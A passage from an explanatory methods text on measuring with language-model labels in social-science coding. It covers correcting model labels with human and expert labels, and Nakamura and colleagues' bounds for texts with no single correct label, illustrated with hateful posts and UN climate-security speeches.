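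These methods rely on the human labels being right. If the coders have copied the model's suggestions, y is nearly equal to f, so the correction shrinks towards zero and the interval narrows around the model's biased estimate. Ordinary disagreement between coders is also a problem. Chew and Williams address it for studies in which two coders label a sample and an expert settles only some of the cases. Their method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions, provided the coders' labels contained useful information.

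### When no single label is correct

Each of these corrections assumes that every text has one right label, even if only an expert panel could determine it. Nakamura and colleagues, whose 14 replications found that models and people struggle with the same texts, argue that some texts have no such label under the coding rules. They give the range of results that the defensible labels allow. For the share of hateful posts, the limits are

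lower = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ) × ŷᵢ

upper = lower + (1/N) Σ Aᵢ

where A is 1 if a post is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't, and ŷ is the label from a person or a model. The lower limit counts every ambiguous post as not hateful, and the upper limit counts every one as hateful. In the invented example, suppose that all 50 posts that split the coders are truly ambiguous. The other 150 include 30 hateful ones, so the share of hateful posts lies between 30/200 and 80/200, or 15% and 40%.

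Labelling more posts would narrow the confidence interval around the 27% estimate, but not the range from 15% to 40%, which comes from the coding rule and the posts themselves. Only a clearer rule could narrow that range. Another published approach is to pick one coder's label at random for each text, repeat the analysis many times and combine the results. Nakamura and colleagues consider this suitable when a right label exists and the coders are unsure of it. They object that when several labels are defensible, the combined result depends on how much weight each interpretation happens to get.

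Researchers can find the ambiguous texts without reading the whole collection. They judge a random sample, use disagreement among several models as a rough guide to the rest, and apply a correction like that of Egami and colleagues to adjust for the models' mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to 4,525 passages from speeches at the United Nations. The original study was about which countries present climate change as a security threat, and its argument was that permanent members of the Security Council have more reason to do so than small island states. Nakamura and colleagues read 200 of the passages and classified 24 as ambiguous. One called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning security or the Security Council.

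An ordinary regression on the models' labels gave precise results, and so did design-based supervised learning that treated the human majority label as correct. Both analyses used only one reading of each ambiguous passage. The ambiguity-aware range was much wider, and other defensible labels for those passages could have reversed the sign of the estimated coefficient.

The method depends on people's judgement of which texts are ambiguous, which others can dispute. In the United Nations example, three researchers marked the doubtful passages, and one of them made the final decision about each. If the researchers miss ambiguous texts, the range will be too narrow. They recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reasonable label, which makes the range wider. When a large share of the texts is ambiguous, the range may be too wide to answer the research question,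 and the researcher will have to improve the coding rules first.
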